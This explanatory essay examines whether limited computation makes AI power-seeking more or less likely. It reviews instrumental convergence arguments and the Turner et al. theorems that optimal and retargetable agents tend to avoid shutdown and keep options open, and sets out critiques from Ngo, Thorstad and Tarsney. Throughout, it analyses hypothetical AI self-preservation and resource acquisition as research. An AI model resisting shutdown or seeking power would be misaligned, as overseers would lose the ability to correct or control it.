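# Whether computational limits weaken or strengthen predictions of AI power-seeking

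## What is being predicted, and which computational limits matter?

In the literature on AI risk, power-seeking is behaviour by which an AI system gains or keeps the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The standard example is resisting shutdown, and another is acquiring money or computing hardware. Since the late 2000s, several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that capable AI systems would tend to behave this way almost regardless of what their designers built them to do, and later work has tried to turn the argument into theorems. The best-known theorems concern agents that always choose the best available course of action. No real system does this. Real systems can use only a finite amount of computation for each decision, and it isn't obvious whether this makes power-seeking more or less likely than the theorems suggest.

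### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them. A chess program is one, and so is a language model that operates a web browser. Formal work on power-seeking mostly describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has five ingredients:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state once the agent has taken an action in the current one;
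- a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, or to each action in a state;
- a discount rate, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, by which a reward loses value for each step it lies in the future.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does in each situation. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and the policy's value is the expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … A reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one if γ is 0.9, and less than a thousandth as much if γ is 0.5. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

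That definition doesn't account for how hard it is to find the policy. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody has computed an optimal policy for the game. A bounded agent has to choose with limited computation.

### Instrumental convergence

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard statement of the informal prediction. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a means to it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some instrumental goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and acquiring resources.

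Self-preservation is the simplest case. An agent whose goal extends into the future can, in many scenarios, do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself. Similarly, even an agent with a modest goal can have a reason to acquire resources. An agent that aims only to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks easy ways to get or use them, or for one that faces rivals of similar strength.

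*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates claims that Bostrom's wording combines. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, including power, would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit adds that these agents will pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

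Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, and he does pursue it, by expecting a monthly salary. He would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Showing that power is useful therefore does not show that an agent would seek it by catastrophic means, and Thorstad contends that the leading arguments, formal and informal, fail to establish that catastrophic claim. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is less critical, concluding that the idea of power as a convergent goal contains some truth but may predict little, because nobody can always rank an agent's options by how much power they confer.

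Computational limits matter more for Goal Pursuit, which depends on how the agent decides what to do, than for Goal Realization, which is about the world. Resources are useful whether or not a particular agent can work out why. Bostrom concentrates on a hypothetical superintelligence because, he writes, a more intelligent agent is more likely, other things equal, to recognise the instrumental reasons it has.

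### A coin, a key and a chest

A toy example illustrates the effect of the limits. An agent in a corridor has six moves, each one step left or right. A coin worth 1 is three steps to its left. A key is two steps to its right, and a chest worth 10 is four steps beyond the key. The key is worth nothing in itself, but only the key opens the chest. The agent cannot reach both the coin and the chest in six moves. For now, γ is assumed to be so close to 1 that discounting makes no difference.

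A planner with a lookahead depth of three can compute three future steps before it acts. The only reward it finds within that range is the coin, so it takes the coin. A planner with a depth of six finds the chest and heads for the key. Planners with depths of four and five still take the coin, because their lookahead reaches the key but not the chest that makes the key useful.

Suppose the three-step planner has also learned, from earlier episodes, to value holding the key at 5. That would be the right average if the chest had been there in half of those episodes. The planner compares 5 with 1 and takes the key. If somebody permanently removes the chest, the planner still takes the key. More training might lower the 5, but planning three steps ahead will not, because it doesn't reach the place where the chest used to be.

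| Planner | Chest in place | Chest removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, no learned values | coin | coin |
| Six steps | key, then chest | coin |
| Three steps, key valued at 5 | key | key |

From the key, the chest is four steps away and still out of view, so whether the planner in the last row goes on to reach it depends on what the planner has learned about the cells beyond the key.

### Four things that "bounded" can mean

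The most obvious limit is short lookahead, which arises because searching further ahead takes much more computation. In the corridor, a three-step search has to examine 8 sequences of moves, and a six-step search has to examine 64. With 30 possible moves at each turn, those numbers would be 27,000 and 729 million.

An agent can also have an inaccurate model of the world. If its predictions are right nine times in ten at each step, and the errors are independent, it foresees three steps correctly 73% of the time and six steps only 53% of the time. These errors reduce the benefit of planning further ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) presents a planner that learns a model of its environment, and tests it at different planning depths on four control tasks. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Planning 20 steps ahead took several times as much computation as the planner's usual six,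 and results were 8.8% to 85.8% lower on three of the four tasks. TD-MPC2, another learned planner, looks only three steps ahead in its official configuration. Such planners observe the world and plan again after each move, so they can work without accurate predictions of the distant future.

Too little exploration in training is a different problem. A system that learns by trial and error can only learn from what it has tried. An agent that moves at random in the corridor reaches the coin within six moves about 22% of the time (14 chances in 64). It reaches the chest only once in 64 attempts on average, because all six moves have to be correct. After a short training run, it may well have learned about the coin and never come across the chest. If it then only applies what it learned in training, it can pass up the key however much computation it has when it acts.

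The remaining limit is reliance on stored responses. Psychologists distinguish goal-directed behaviour, which uses a model of the world to work out consequences, from habitual behaviour, which does not. *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes* notes that repeated training tends to turn goal-directed behaviour into habit. The machine-learning counterpart of a habit is an amortised strategy, in which a system does no fresh planning and reuses a response that it computed earlier or that earlier training reinforced. The 5 attached to the key is a small part of such a strategy.

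Engineers often combine stored values with short lookahead. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds up the rewards over a few steps, then adds a learned estimate of the rewards after that, so a short search can still account for distant events. In one test, searching five steps ahead did much better than searching one, but searching nine did no better than searching five.

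People may plan similarly. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 driving on a simulated highway in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Their model combines planners that look different distances ahead, each with its own learned estimate of what lies beyond that distance. It predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard model with no limit on how far ahead it plans.

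How much a short window matters therefore depends on how accurate the stored values are. If the chest is always there and the three-step planner has learned to value the key at 10, it goes for the key just as the six-step planner does. Kim and colleagues explain that the depth setting matters in their own training method because the learned estimates are imperfect. If the estimates were exactly right for the policy in use, the setting would make no difference, on average, to how training scores an action.

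### Why short lookahead is not heavy discounting

A planner that looks three steps ahead and an agent with a low discount factor (γ) can both seem short-sighted, and researchers sometimes describe them in the same terms. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024), for instance, treats choosing a planning horizon as choosing a discount factor. Predictions of power-seeking need to distinguish a limit on how far ahead an agent plans from a low weight on future rewards.

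Alexander Turner, who led the work on the best-known power-seeking theorems, drew the distinction in the comments under his 2019 forum post *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. A reader had taken "farsightedness" to mean how many of the possible states an agent can see. Turner replied that he meant the discount factor γ, and that his theorems assume the agent computes the optimal policy for its reward function at that γ. The theorems do not model an agent that is short-sighted because it can only compute policies for states near its current one.

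Discounting multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, which shrinks as k grows but never reaches zero, whereas a cut-off multiplies every reward beyond the window by zero. Kim and colleagues give a short proof that no choice of γ makes the two patterns match, even if all the weights are scaled by the same factor.

In the corridor with γ at 0.4, the coin is worth 0.4³ = 0.064 at the start and the chest is worth 10 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.041, so an optimal agent takes the coin. If the chest holds 16 instead of 10, it is worth about 0.066 at the start, and the same agent goes for the key. The three-step planner with no learned values takes the coin even if the chest holds a million. In Bostrom's larger-scale example, an agent that discounts the future exponentially could still find it worthwhile to keep sending out probes to gather resources, because the discount shrinks a later probe's cost along with its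 payoff. An agent that cannot compute that far ahead cannot compare the two.

Extra computation also affects the two agents differently. A heavily discounting agent that takes the coin has made no mistake by the standard of its own reward function, and a faster computer would not change its choice. The three-step planner with γ near 1 misses 9 units of reward because it can't plan far enough ahead to find them, and it would pass up the coin if it could plan three steps further.

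A fixed window also slides forward with the agent, which can abruptly change how much a reward counts. The chest counts for nothing at the start, but for the full 10 once the agent is one step past the key. Geometric discounting produces no such jump, because the relative weight of two rewards at fixed dates stays the same as they draw nearer. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) shows that these shifts can make an agent that cares only about a fixed number of steps ahead behave very badly in some environments. It also notes that such agents are common, for example in game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth.

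### The two sides of the dispute

One side holds that computational limits weaken the prediction. The key becomes useful only at the sixth step, so a planner that looks five steps ahead has no reason to take it. A power grab, an attempt to take control from people on a large scale, would presumably need a much longer chain of steps, with the reward at the end and many points where one wrong prediction would ruin the plan. Trial and error in training would rarely discover such a plan either. On this view, the optimal agents in the theorems are alarming largely because they are assumed to search without computational limits, and real systems will mostly take nearer rewards, like the coins.

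The other side argues that computational limits strengthen the prediction, or at least change it. An agent that cannot plan as far as the chest needs some other guide to which cells are worth reaching. Keys, money and open options serve so many purposes that a learned preference for them is a reasonable guide. Turner granted in the same exchange that gaining power is a good heuristic for an agent that can compute only its near surroundings. Such a preference can also persist after the reason for it is gone. If the chest is removed, the six-step planner leaves the key alone, but the three-step planner with the learned value still picks it up.

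The corridor example does not show which effect is larger in real systems, and the two sides may partly be arguing about different things. Picking up a key is a modest gain in resources, the sort of behaviour Goal Pursuit predicts. The long plan that a short-sighted agent fails to find is closer to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. An agent could collect far more keys than an optimal one would and still never attempt a power grab, unless what it learned about keys carries over to control over people.

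## What do the theorems about optimal agents prove?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves the best-known theorems about power-seeking. The agent acts in a finite Markov decision process, sees the whole state, and follows an optimal policy. The theorems concern which actions are optimal for most reward functions, rather than for a particular one.

### A formula for power

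Turner and colleagues put a number on the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. If the goal is to collect the rewards that a function R assigns, the most an agent can achieve from state s is the value of an optimal policy, written V*_R(s, γ). They average this over many reward functions and make two corrections:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

- D is a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over functions R drawn from it.
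- R(s) is the reward for the state the agent is already in. The agent has no control over that reward, so the formula subtracts it.
- The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a total into an average. After the subtraction, the remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Without the factor, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose which of two states to stay in has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With n states to choose from, its POWER is n/(n + 1). A second state therefore adds about 0.17, while a hundredth adds about 0.0001.

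The formula assumes the agent has the best policy for every goal, even if it could never find that policy. In an example from Turner and colleagues, some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win.

They also construct an environment in which this matters. An agent chooses between two places, each with an astronomically large number of actions. In the left-hand place, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. In the right-hand place, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the others to a fifth. With random rewards as before, POWER is 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost never find the actions that lead to the third and fourth end states, so in practice it has only one usable end state on the right, compared with two on the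 left.

They therefore define a second measure, which uses the best policy the agent knows instead of the optimal one. By that measure, the left-hand place offers more power, so a computational limit can change which action counts as power-seeking. The main theorems use the first measure.

### Keeping options open

To compare how many options two actions leave open, Turner and colleagues describe each policy's future by a visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits to every state. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, an agent that stays in one state forever has 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 discounted visits to that state and none to any other. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of discounted visits times reward.

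Suppose an agent can shut down, enter a left-hand room or enter a right-hand room, and cannot undo its choice. Each room has two cells. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either cell or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one cell but must leave the other as soon as it arrives. If you relabel the left-hand cells as right-hand cells, every future in the left-hand room becomes a possible future in the right-hand room, so the right-hand set of futures "contains a copy" of the left-hand set. The right-hand set also contains an extra future, in which the agent stays in the cell that matches the one it must leave on the left.

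The theorem is that, under these conditions, going right is optimal for most reward functions at every γ from 0 to 1. The proof pairs each reward function that makes the left-hand room strictly better with the one obtained by swapping the rewards of matching cells. After the swap, the right-hand room has a future as good as the best left-hand one was before, and no left-hand future is better than the best right-hand one was before. Going right is therefore strictly better. Since each reward function that makes going left better has its own partner that makes going right better, those that make going left better cannot be in the majority.

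"Most" has a special meaning here. For any reward function, among all the versions made by shuffling its rewards among the states, at least as many strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The theorem counts every shuffle equally and does not establish how likely a designer or a training process is to produce each one.

### The Pac-Man count

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the counting with the video game Pac-Man. They go on to extend it to agents that do not choose optimally, but their first example is an ordinary maximiser. Pac-Man dies if he goes left, because a ghost is waiting there. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. There are six possible orders:

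| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple |

Two of the six orders favour death and four favour survival, because survival leads to two of the three outcomes. These counts don't depend on death being painful or on the game's usual score. If survival led to 999 outcomes, and no two outcomes had the same utility, death would be best in one of every thousand orders.

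The count assumes that only the final outcome matters, as it does for an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future (the limit as γ approaches 1). Suppose the path to the fruit begins with a stretch of maze with its own random reward. An agent with γ near 0 would compare only that stretch with death, and each would be better for half of the reward functions. As γ rises towards 1, the share that favours survival rises from a half to two thirds.

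Turner and colleagues prove separate theorems for the two cases. The theorem about rooms holds at every γ but requires futures that match step by step, and they acknowledge that few environments have this symmetry. The average-reward theorems compare only where the agent can end up, so they apply much more widely.

### Where the conditions fail

Randomness in the environment is one thing that can stop the theorem from applying. Suppose a ghost moves at random and its position is part of the state. Each policy that survives then leads to a probability distribution over many end states, while immediate death still leads to one end state for certain. Relabelling states cannot turn a certain outcome into a distribution over several, so the futures after survival no longer contain a copy of the future after death. Survival may well still be best for most goals, but that would need a different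 proof. Turner and colleagues concede that irregular randomness makes their condition hard to meet, and leave "almost similar" sets of futures to later work.

The average-reward result for a fork in the road also doesn't apply if the agent can turn back. The result requires the two branches to lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes, but an agent that can turn back can reach everything on one branch by way of the other, so the sets overlap. Reversible moves hardly affect POWER either. If the agent can move between two states in one step each way, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ is 0.99.

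In environments with cycles, the action that is usually optimal can be one that gives up power. One example is a one-way street with four parking spaces, where a driver can stay in the current space or move on to the next. With random rewards and γ near 1, POWER is 4/5 at the first space, 3/4 at the second, 2/3 at the third and 1/2 at the last. The driver keeps the most power by staying at the first space, but a later space is best for three quarters of reward functions, so moving on is usually optimal.

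The lengths of cycles matter too. If one branch contains a cycle of two states and the other contains only longer cycles, relabelling states cannot match the two-state cycle to any cycle in the second branch, however many that branch has.

Turner and colleagues include a similar warning in an appendix. In one of their small environments, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast to 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The theorems show that in certain environments most goals favour the action that keeps more options open, so it would be wrong to summarise them as "optimal agents maximise power".

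### What is proved about shutdown and resources

The shutdown result is a corollary for agents that maximise average reward. If such an agent has several states in which it could remain forever, then for any one of them, most shuffles of its reward function make the agent end up elsewhere. Models often represent shutdown as one such state, with no exit, so under most shuffles the agent avoids entering it.

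The same corollary applies to harmless resting places. Turner and colleagues point out that a robot will tend not to idle forever at one spot in the middle of a room. It may still pass through that spot because it can leave again, and shutdown differs only in that it is permanent.

From this they infer that real agents that maximised average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if physically possible. This inference goes beyond the model, in which nobody tries to deactivate the agent and the agent only has to choose a path that avoids one state.

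The claim about resources is weaker still, because Turner and colleagues conjecture but do not prove that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. Their formal model has no second agent that could lose what the first gains, and they write that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER would disempower others. They also acknowledge that designers try to specify good reward functions rather than pick shuffles at random, but think it may be hard to find reward functions that avoid harmful power-seeking.

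### Ngo and Turner on optimal policies

Even where the theorems apply, it isn't clear that we can learn much about real systems from optimal policies. Turner had claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong convergent instrumental goals. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied in a forum thread that this depends on how the agent develops. He said that training an intelligent planner with no goals on a random reward function would probably produce such an agent, but a randomly initialised neural network would probably get stuck in a local optimum (behaviour that no small change improves) and never learn to think in terms of goals. Turner agreed that the path of training matters as well as the optimum.

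Ngo went further and called it misguided to think about optimal policies at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive fitness, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and people with that arrangement would probably be born knowing vast amounts. We can learn nothing about how real people behave from studying that policy.

Turner defended studying optimal policies partly because researchers train agents with algorithms that provably converge to an optimal policy, although he admitted that the proofs cover only simple algorithms that nobody uses for serious tasks. He also argued that optimal behaviour is easier to analyse and a sensible place to start, much as physicists start with a simplified model and then ask which differences from the real system matter.

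Ngo objected that the idealisation describes a different phenomenon. He argued that an optimal policy for a table of states is a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. In anything like the real world, finding the optimal policy would take infinite computation. He also argued that you can understand a real system without understanding the optimum. He said he knew almost nothing about the optimal way to play the video game StarCraft, but could still say that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, was not going to take over the world.

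Turner conceded part of this in one reply. Suppose the laws of physics would give an agent godlike power if it carried out some convoluted series of actions. Doing so would be optimal for most goals, but it would be silly to predict that a real agent will do it, because a real agent won't find the sequence. He argued that avoiding shutdown is different because people can already see that staying on helps an agent achieve most goals, so a reasonably intelligent agent could see it too.

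This defence relies on the theorem and also assumes that the agent can find the better policy. That assumption is easy to grant for a simple choice such as staying switched on, but a power grab that requires a long series of correct steps is closer to the godhood case.

Ngo ended by saying that instrumental convergence concerns an agent's learned goals, which may differ greatly from the reward functions used to train it. If neural networks turn out to be good at learning rules of conduct but bad at learning to pursue outcomes, training on almost any reward function could produce agents that do well without developing convergent instrumental goals.

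Turner later wrote in a note on the thread that Ngo had been very right about optimal policies and that ignoring him had been a serious error. He still thinks the theorems show something interesting, but about the goals an agent uses in its own planning rather than about optimal policies for a reward function. In May 2023 he added a similar warning to his post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, saying that its narrow technical claims were correct but that the post was "practically irrelevant to alignment".

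### Dreamland

Most of Thorstad's objections have nothing to do with computation. One is that the theorems do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Resistance to shutdown matters once an agent is trying to disempower humanity, but it doesn't show that the agent would try. A tendency to seek POWER doesn't show this either, since an agent can seek POWER to be in a better position to save the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

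He also objects that the counting argument can favor a harmless outcome. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available in either of the two rooms, so entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

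To see how strong the effect is, suppose the left path in the Pac-Man example leads to eight dream states instead of a ghost, and the agent can stay in any of them. With the two fruits, there are now ten possible outcomes. If all their utilities are different, the best outcome is a dream state in 80% of shuffles.

Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorems face a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, then designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. They can instead reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. That reply is sensible, but it means that counting states isn't enough to predict what an agent will do, so shutdown can't be unattractive merely because it is one state among many.

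The count depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. A critic of Turner pointed out that you can add a log of past actions to every state, which turns the environment into a branching tree. If each state has the same number of branches, and rewards are independent and random, every state has equal POWER, although the agent can do exactly what it could before. Turner accepted this and said that instrumental convergence does not apply to environments described that way.

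Defenders can say that some ways of dividing up the world are more natural than others, and that realistic goals depend on features such as money or working hardware. They may well be right, but they are then relying on assumptions about what agents want, which the theorems were supposed to avoid.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so it matters little that shuffled versions of those values would recommend something else. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her, and assigns these outcomes values of 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the shuffles favour one of the crimes. Yet he isn't at all likely to commit one, because his upbringing could not easily have given him the shuffled values. Predicting what an AI system will do similarly requires knowing which values its training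 could easily have produced, and the theorems' model doesn't include training.

This is a strong objection to reading "most" as a probability, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Thorstad's confidence that training will do so is based on separate claims about how well advanced systems learn morality.

### When the prediction is firmest

Tarsney asks how much of the idea holds under fewer assumptions. His agent faces a decision tree and may assign any utilities to the final outcomes, so its goal need not be a sum of rewards over time. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and that, as far as anyone knows, each outcome is equally likely to have a given utility.

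An agent's options form a set of lotteries, each of which assigns a probability to every outcome. If one choice offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Real choices rarely meet either condition, because they usually remove some options while adding others.

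Comparing sets after relabelling, as Turner and colleagues do, covers more cases but can predict less. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives outcomes A, B and C with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels A and B turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a copy of the upper branch and an extra option. But an agent goes up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A, and the two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make going down more likely.

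Some options can't be ranked by power. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and must choose between two branches. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's chance to 25% and splits the remaining probability equally among the others. An agent that likes every outcome but one prefers the first branch because it can be certain of avoiding the bad outcome, while an agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second because its chance of success is 25% instead of 11%. We can't say which branch an agent is more likely to take without knowing something about its goals.

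The prediction becomes much firmer when absolute power is available. An agent that can bring about any outcome with certainty can do at least as well as it could in any other position, whatever its goals are. Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, and that an agent might accept large sacrifices or risks to get it. It might still decline if its prospects were already very good or the attempt required too great a sacrifice. He thinks the theory may be of little use for predicting what agents will do in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful individuals cannot hope for anything close to absolute power.

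### Which objections depend on optimality

Ngo's objection about infinite computation applies only to optimal agents. It would not apply to a theory of agents that search a short way ahead or learn by trial and error. Most of the other objections would remain. Random ghosts and reversible moves are features of the environment, so bounded agents face them too. Dreamland, the shuffled values, and Ngo's point that learned goals may differ from reward functions all challenge the practice of counting goals, and making the agent worse at planning does not justify the count. Tarsney's unranked choices would also remain, since the agents in his example both plan correctly and disagree because they want different things.

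Computational limits matter more to his result about absolute power. His agent values each branch of the tree by the best strategy it contains, so it recognises a route to near-absolute power, however long and complicated. A bounded agent might judge such power worth having but not know how to get it.

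## Do the results hold for agents that do not optimise?

Turner and Tadepalli argue that the power-seeking results don't require optimal agents. If they are right, Ngo's complaint about infinite computation matters less. On their account, the results depend on retargetability, which means that changing an agent's goal parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Perfect maximisers are retargetable, but so are agents that settle for a good enough option, and even agents that pick the worst one available.

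### A procedure and its parameter

The theory represents a way of making decisions as a function p(X | θ), the probability that an agent whose goal is set by the parameter θ brings about one of the outcomes in the set X. In the Pac-Man example, θ lists the utilities of death, the cherry and the apple. Set A contains only death, and set B contains the two fruits. If death has a utility of 10 and the fruits have less, a maximiser has p(A | θ) = 1 and p(B | θ) = 0, while a noisier agent might have 0.6 and 0.4. Both agents "favour" death under that θ, which means only that death is more likely than survival.

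The orbit of θ is the set of vectors you can get by shuffling its entries. The six orders of 10, 5 and 0 make up one orbit. The utilities 10, 0 and 0 have an orbit of only three, because exchanging the two zeros changes nothing. The results compare how many members of each orbit favour A and how many favour B.

The parameter doesn't have to be a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure with six numbered settings. Setting 1 sends Pac-Man to his death, and the other five keep him alive by sending him to fruit, although there are only two fruits. A designer could just as easily have made five settings lead to death. So what "most settings" do depends on how the designer built the parameter, as well as on how many outcomes are available.

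### The counting proof

In the simplest case, a procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single shuffle turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B. For the maximiser, swapping the utilities of death and the cherry is such a shuffle. Because every shuffle can be undone, the pairing argument about the two rooms still applies, so at least as many members of each orbit favour B as favour A.

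The stronger version uses n shuffles and has three conditions, which must hold within each orbit:

- each of the n shuffles turns every setting that favours A into one that favours B;
- the procedure accepts all the settings that result;
- no two of the shuffles ever give the same result, even from different starting points.

Turner and Tadepalli prove that when these conditions hold, the members of each orbit that favour B outnumber those that favour A by at least n to one. Suppose k members favour A. Each of the n shuffles turns them into k different members that favour B, and no two shuffles produce the same member, so at least nk members favour B.

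Pac-Man is an example with n = 2. Utilities are listed here in the order death, cherry, apple. A maximiser favours death under (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5). Swapping death's utility with the cherry's gives (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5), and swapping it with the apple's gives (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). The maximiser therefore favours survival under four different assignments of utility and death under two.

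The theorem fails without the condition about overlaps. Turner and Tadepalli construct a procedure with utilities 1, 2 and 3 that favours death under the orders (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1) and survival under the other three. Either swap turns each of the three orders that favour death into one that favours survival. But the six results include only three different orders, each appearing twice, so as many orders favour death as favour survival.

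The guaranteed majority grows with n, which answers a question that the theorems about optimal agents left open. Turner and colleagues had shown that at least half of each orbit favours the larger set of options, and asked whether a much larger set would guarantee a bigger majority. In one of their small environments, the agent can end up in any of four states, one of which represents shutdown. The guaranteed share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal rises there from a half to three quarters. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), summarises the result as showing that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases.

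### Choosers that do not maximise

Checking these conditions for one procedure at a time would be slow, so Turner and Tadepalli prove a result for all procedures whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. As in the earlier theorems, the larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one. The relabelling that matches the copies must also leave the full set of available options unchanged.

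This happens because such a procedure ignores labels. If it picks death with some probability when death is worth 10 and the cherry 5, it must pick the cherry with the same probability when the two utilities are swapped. The chance of surviving with either fruit is at least the chance of getting the cherry. So for every ordering of the utilities that favours death, the swapped ordering favours survival at least as strongly.

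The class includes several familiar models of imperfect choice:

- A random chooser gives every outcome the same probability and ignores the utilities.
- A satisficer picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold.
- A Boltzmann-rational agent picks an option of utility u with a probability proportional to e^(u/T). The number T is its temperature, and a higher temperature makes it choose more randomly.
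- A quantiliser has a base distribution, which gives each option a probability before any selection. It ranks the options by expected utility and samples from the top fraction q of that distribution.
- A utility minimiser picks the worst option. This is the same as maximising the utilities with their signs reversed.
- A best-of-k chooser draws k options at random and takes the best of them.

A Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 chooses each outcome with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005. Pac-Man therefore almost certainly dies if death is worth 10, and almost certainly survives if one of the two fruits is worth 10. Death is worth 10 in two of the six possible orders, so two orders favour death and four favour survival, just as for the maximiser.

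A satisficer with a threshold of 3 instead chooses with equal probability between the outcomes worth 10 and 5. If death is worth 0, both of these outcomes are fruits, so Pac-Man is certain to survive. If death is worth 10 or 5, only one of them is a fruit, so Pac-Man has an even chance of surviving. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the six orders and equally likely in the other four.

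| Chooser | Orders favouring survival | Orders favouring death | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Minimiser | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann, temperature 20 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Best of two random draws | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Stubborn (always death) | 0 | 6 | 0 |

Turner and Tadepalli write in a caption that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival for each chooser they tabulate, but their own figures for the satisficer show only one third. The theorem still holds because it ignores ties and requires only that at least twice as many orders strictly favour survival as strictly favour the alternative. For the satisficer, those counts are two and zero.

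The stubborn chooser picks death whatever the utilities are. Shuffling them never makes it choose the fruit, so it isn't retargetable from death to the fruit and the theorem does not apply to it.

In the row for temperature 20, the agent is worse at getting what it wants but favours survival more consistently. This is because it chooses an outcome worth 10 with a probability of only about 0.42, so even when death is the best outcome, it is more likely to choose one of the two fruits. As the temperature rises further, the agent's behaviour approaches that of the random chooser, which survives two times in three.

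Every chooser in the table except the stubborn one survives two times in three, averaged over the six orders. A procedure that ignores labels must give each of the three outcomes the same average probability, and two of the three are fruits. The tendency to survive therefore comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from skill at choosing. So objections to counting outcomes, such as Thorstad's Dreamland, apply to these choosers as much as to optimal ones.

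The proof for quantilisers is narrower than the others because it assumes a uniform base distribution, which gives every option the same probability. If the base distribution instead gives death a probability of 80% and each fruit 10%, a quantiliser with q = 1 samples from that distribution and dies 80% of the time, however the utilities are ordered. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the result still holds if every option in the larger set is at least as probable as every option in the smaller one. A base distribution that gives extreme plans low probability would not meet that condition. Quantilisers also have a separate safety bound that does not depend on these theorems.

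### Choosing a destination and getting there

All these choosers are worse than a maximiser at picking an outcome, but they are just as good at reaching the one they pick. The random chooser, for example, selects a final outcome at random and then follows a policy that produces it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this with driving to a random destination, which is different from turning the steering wheel at random.

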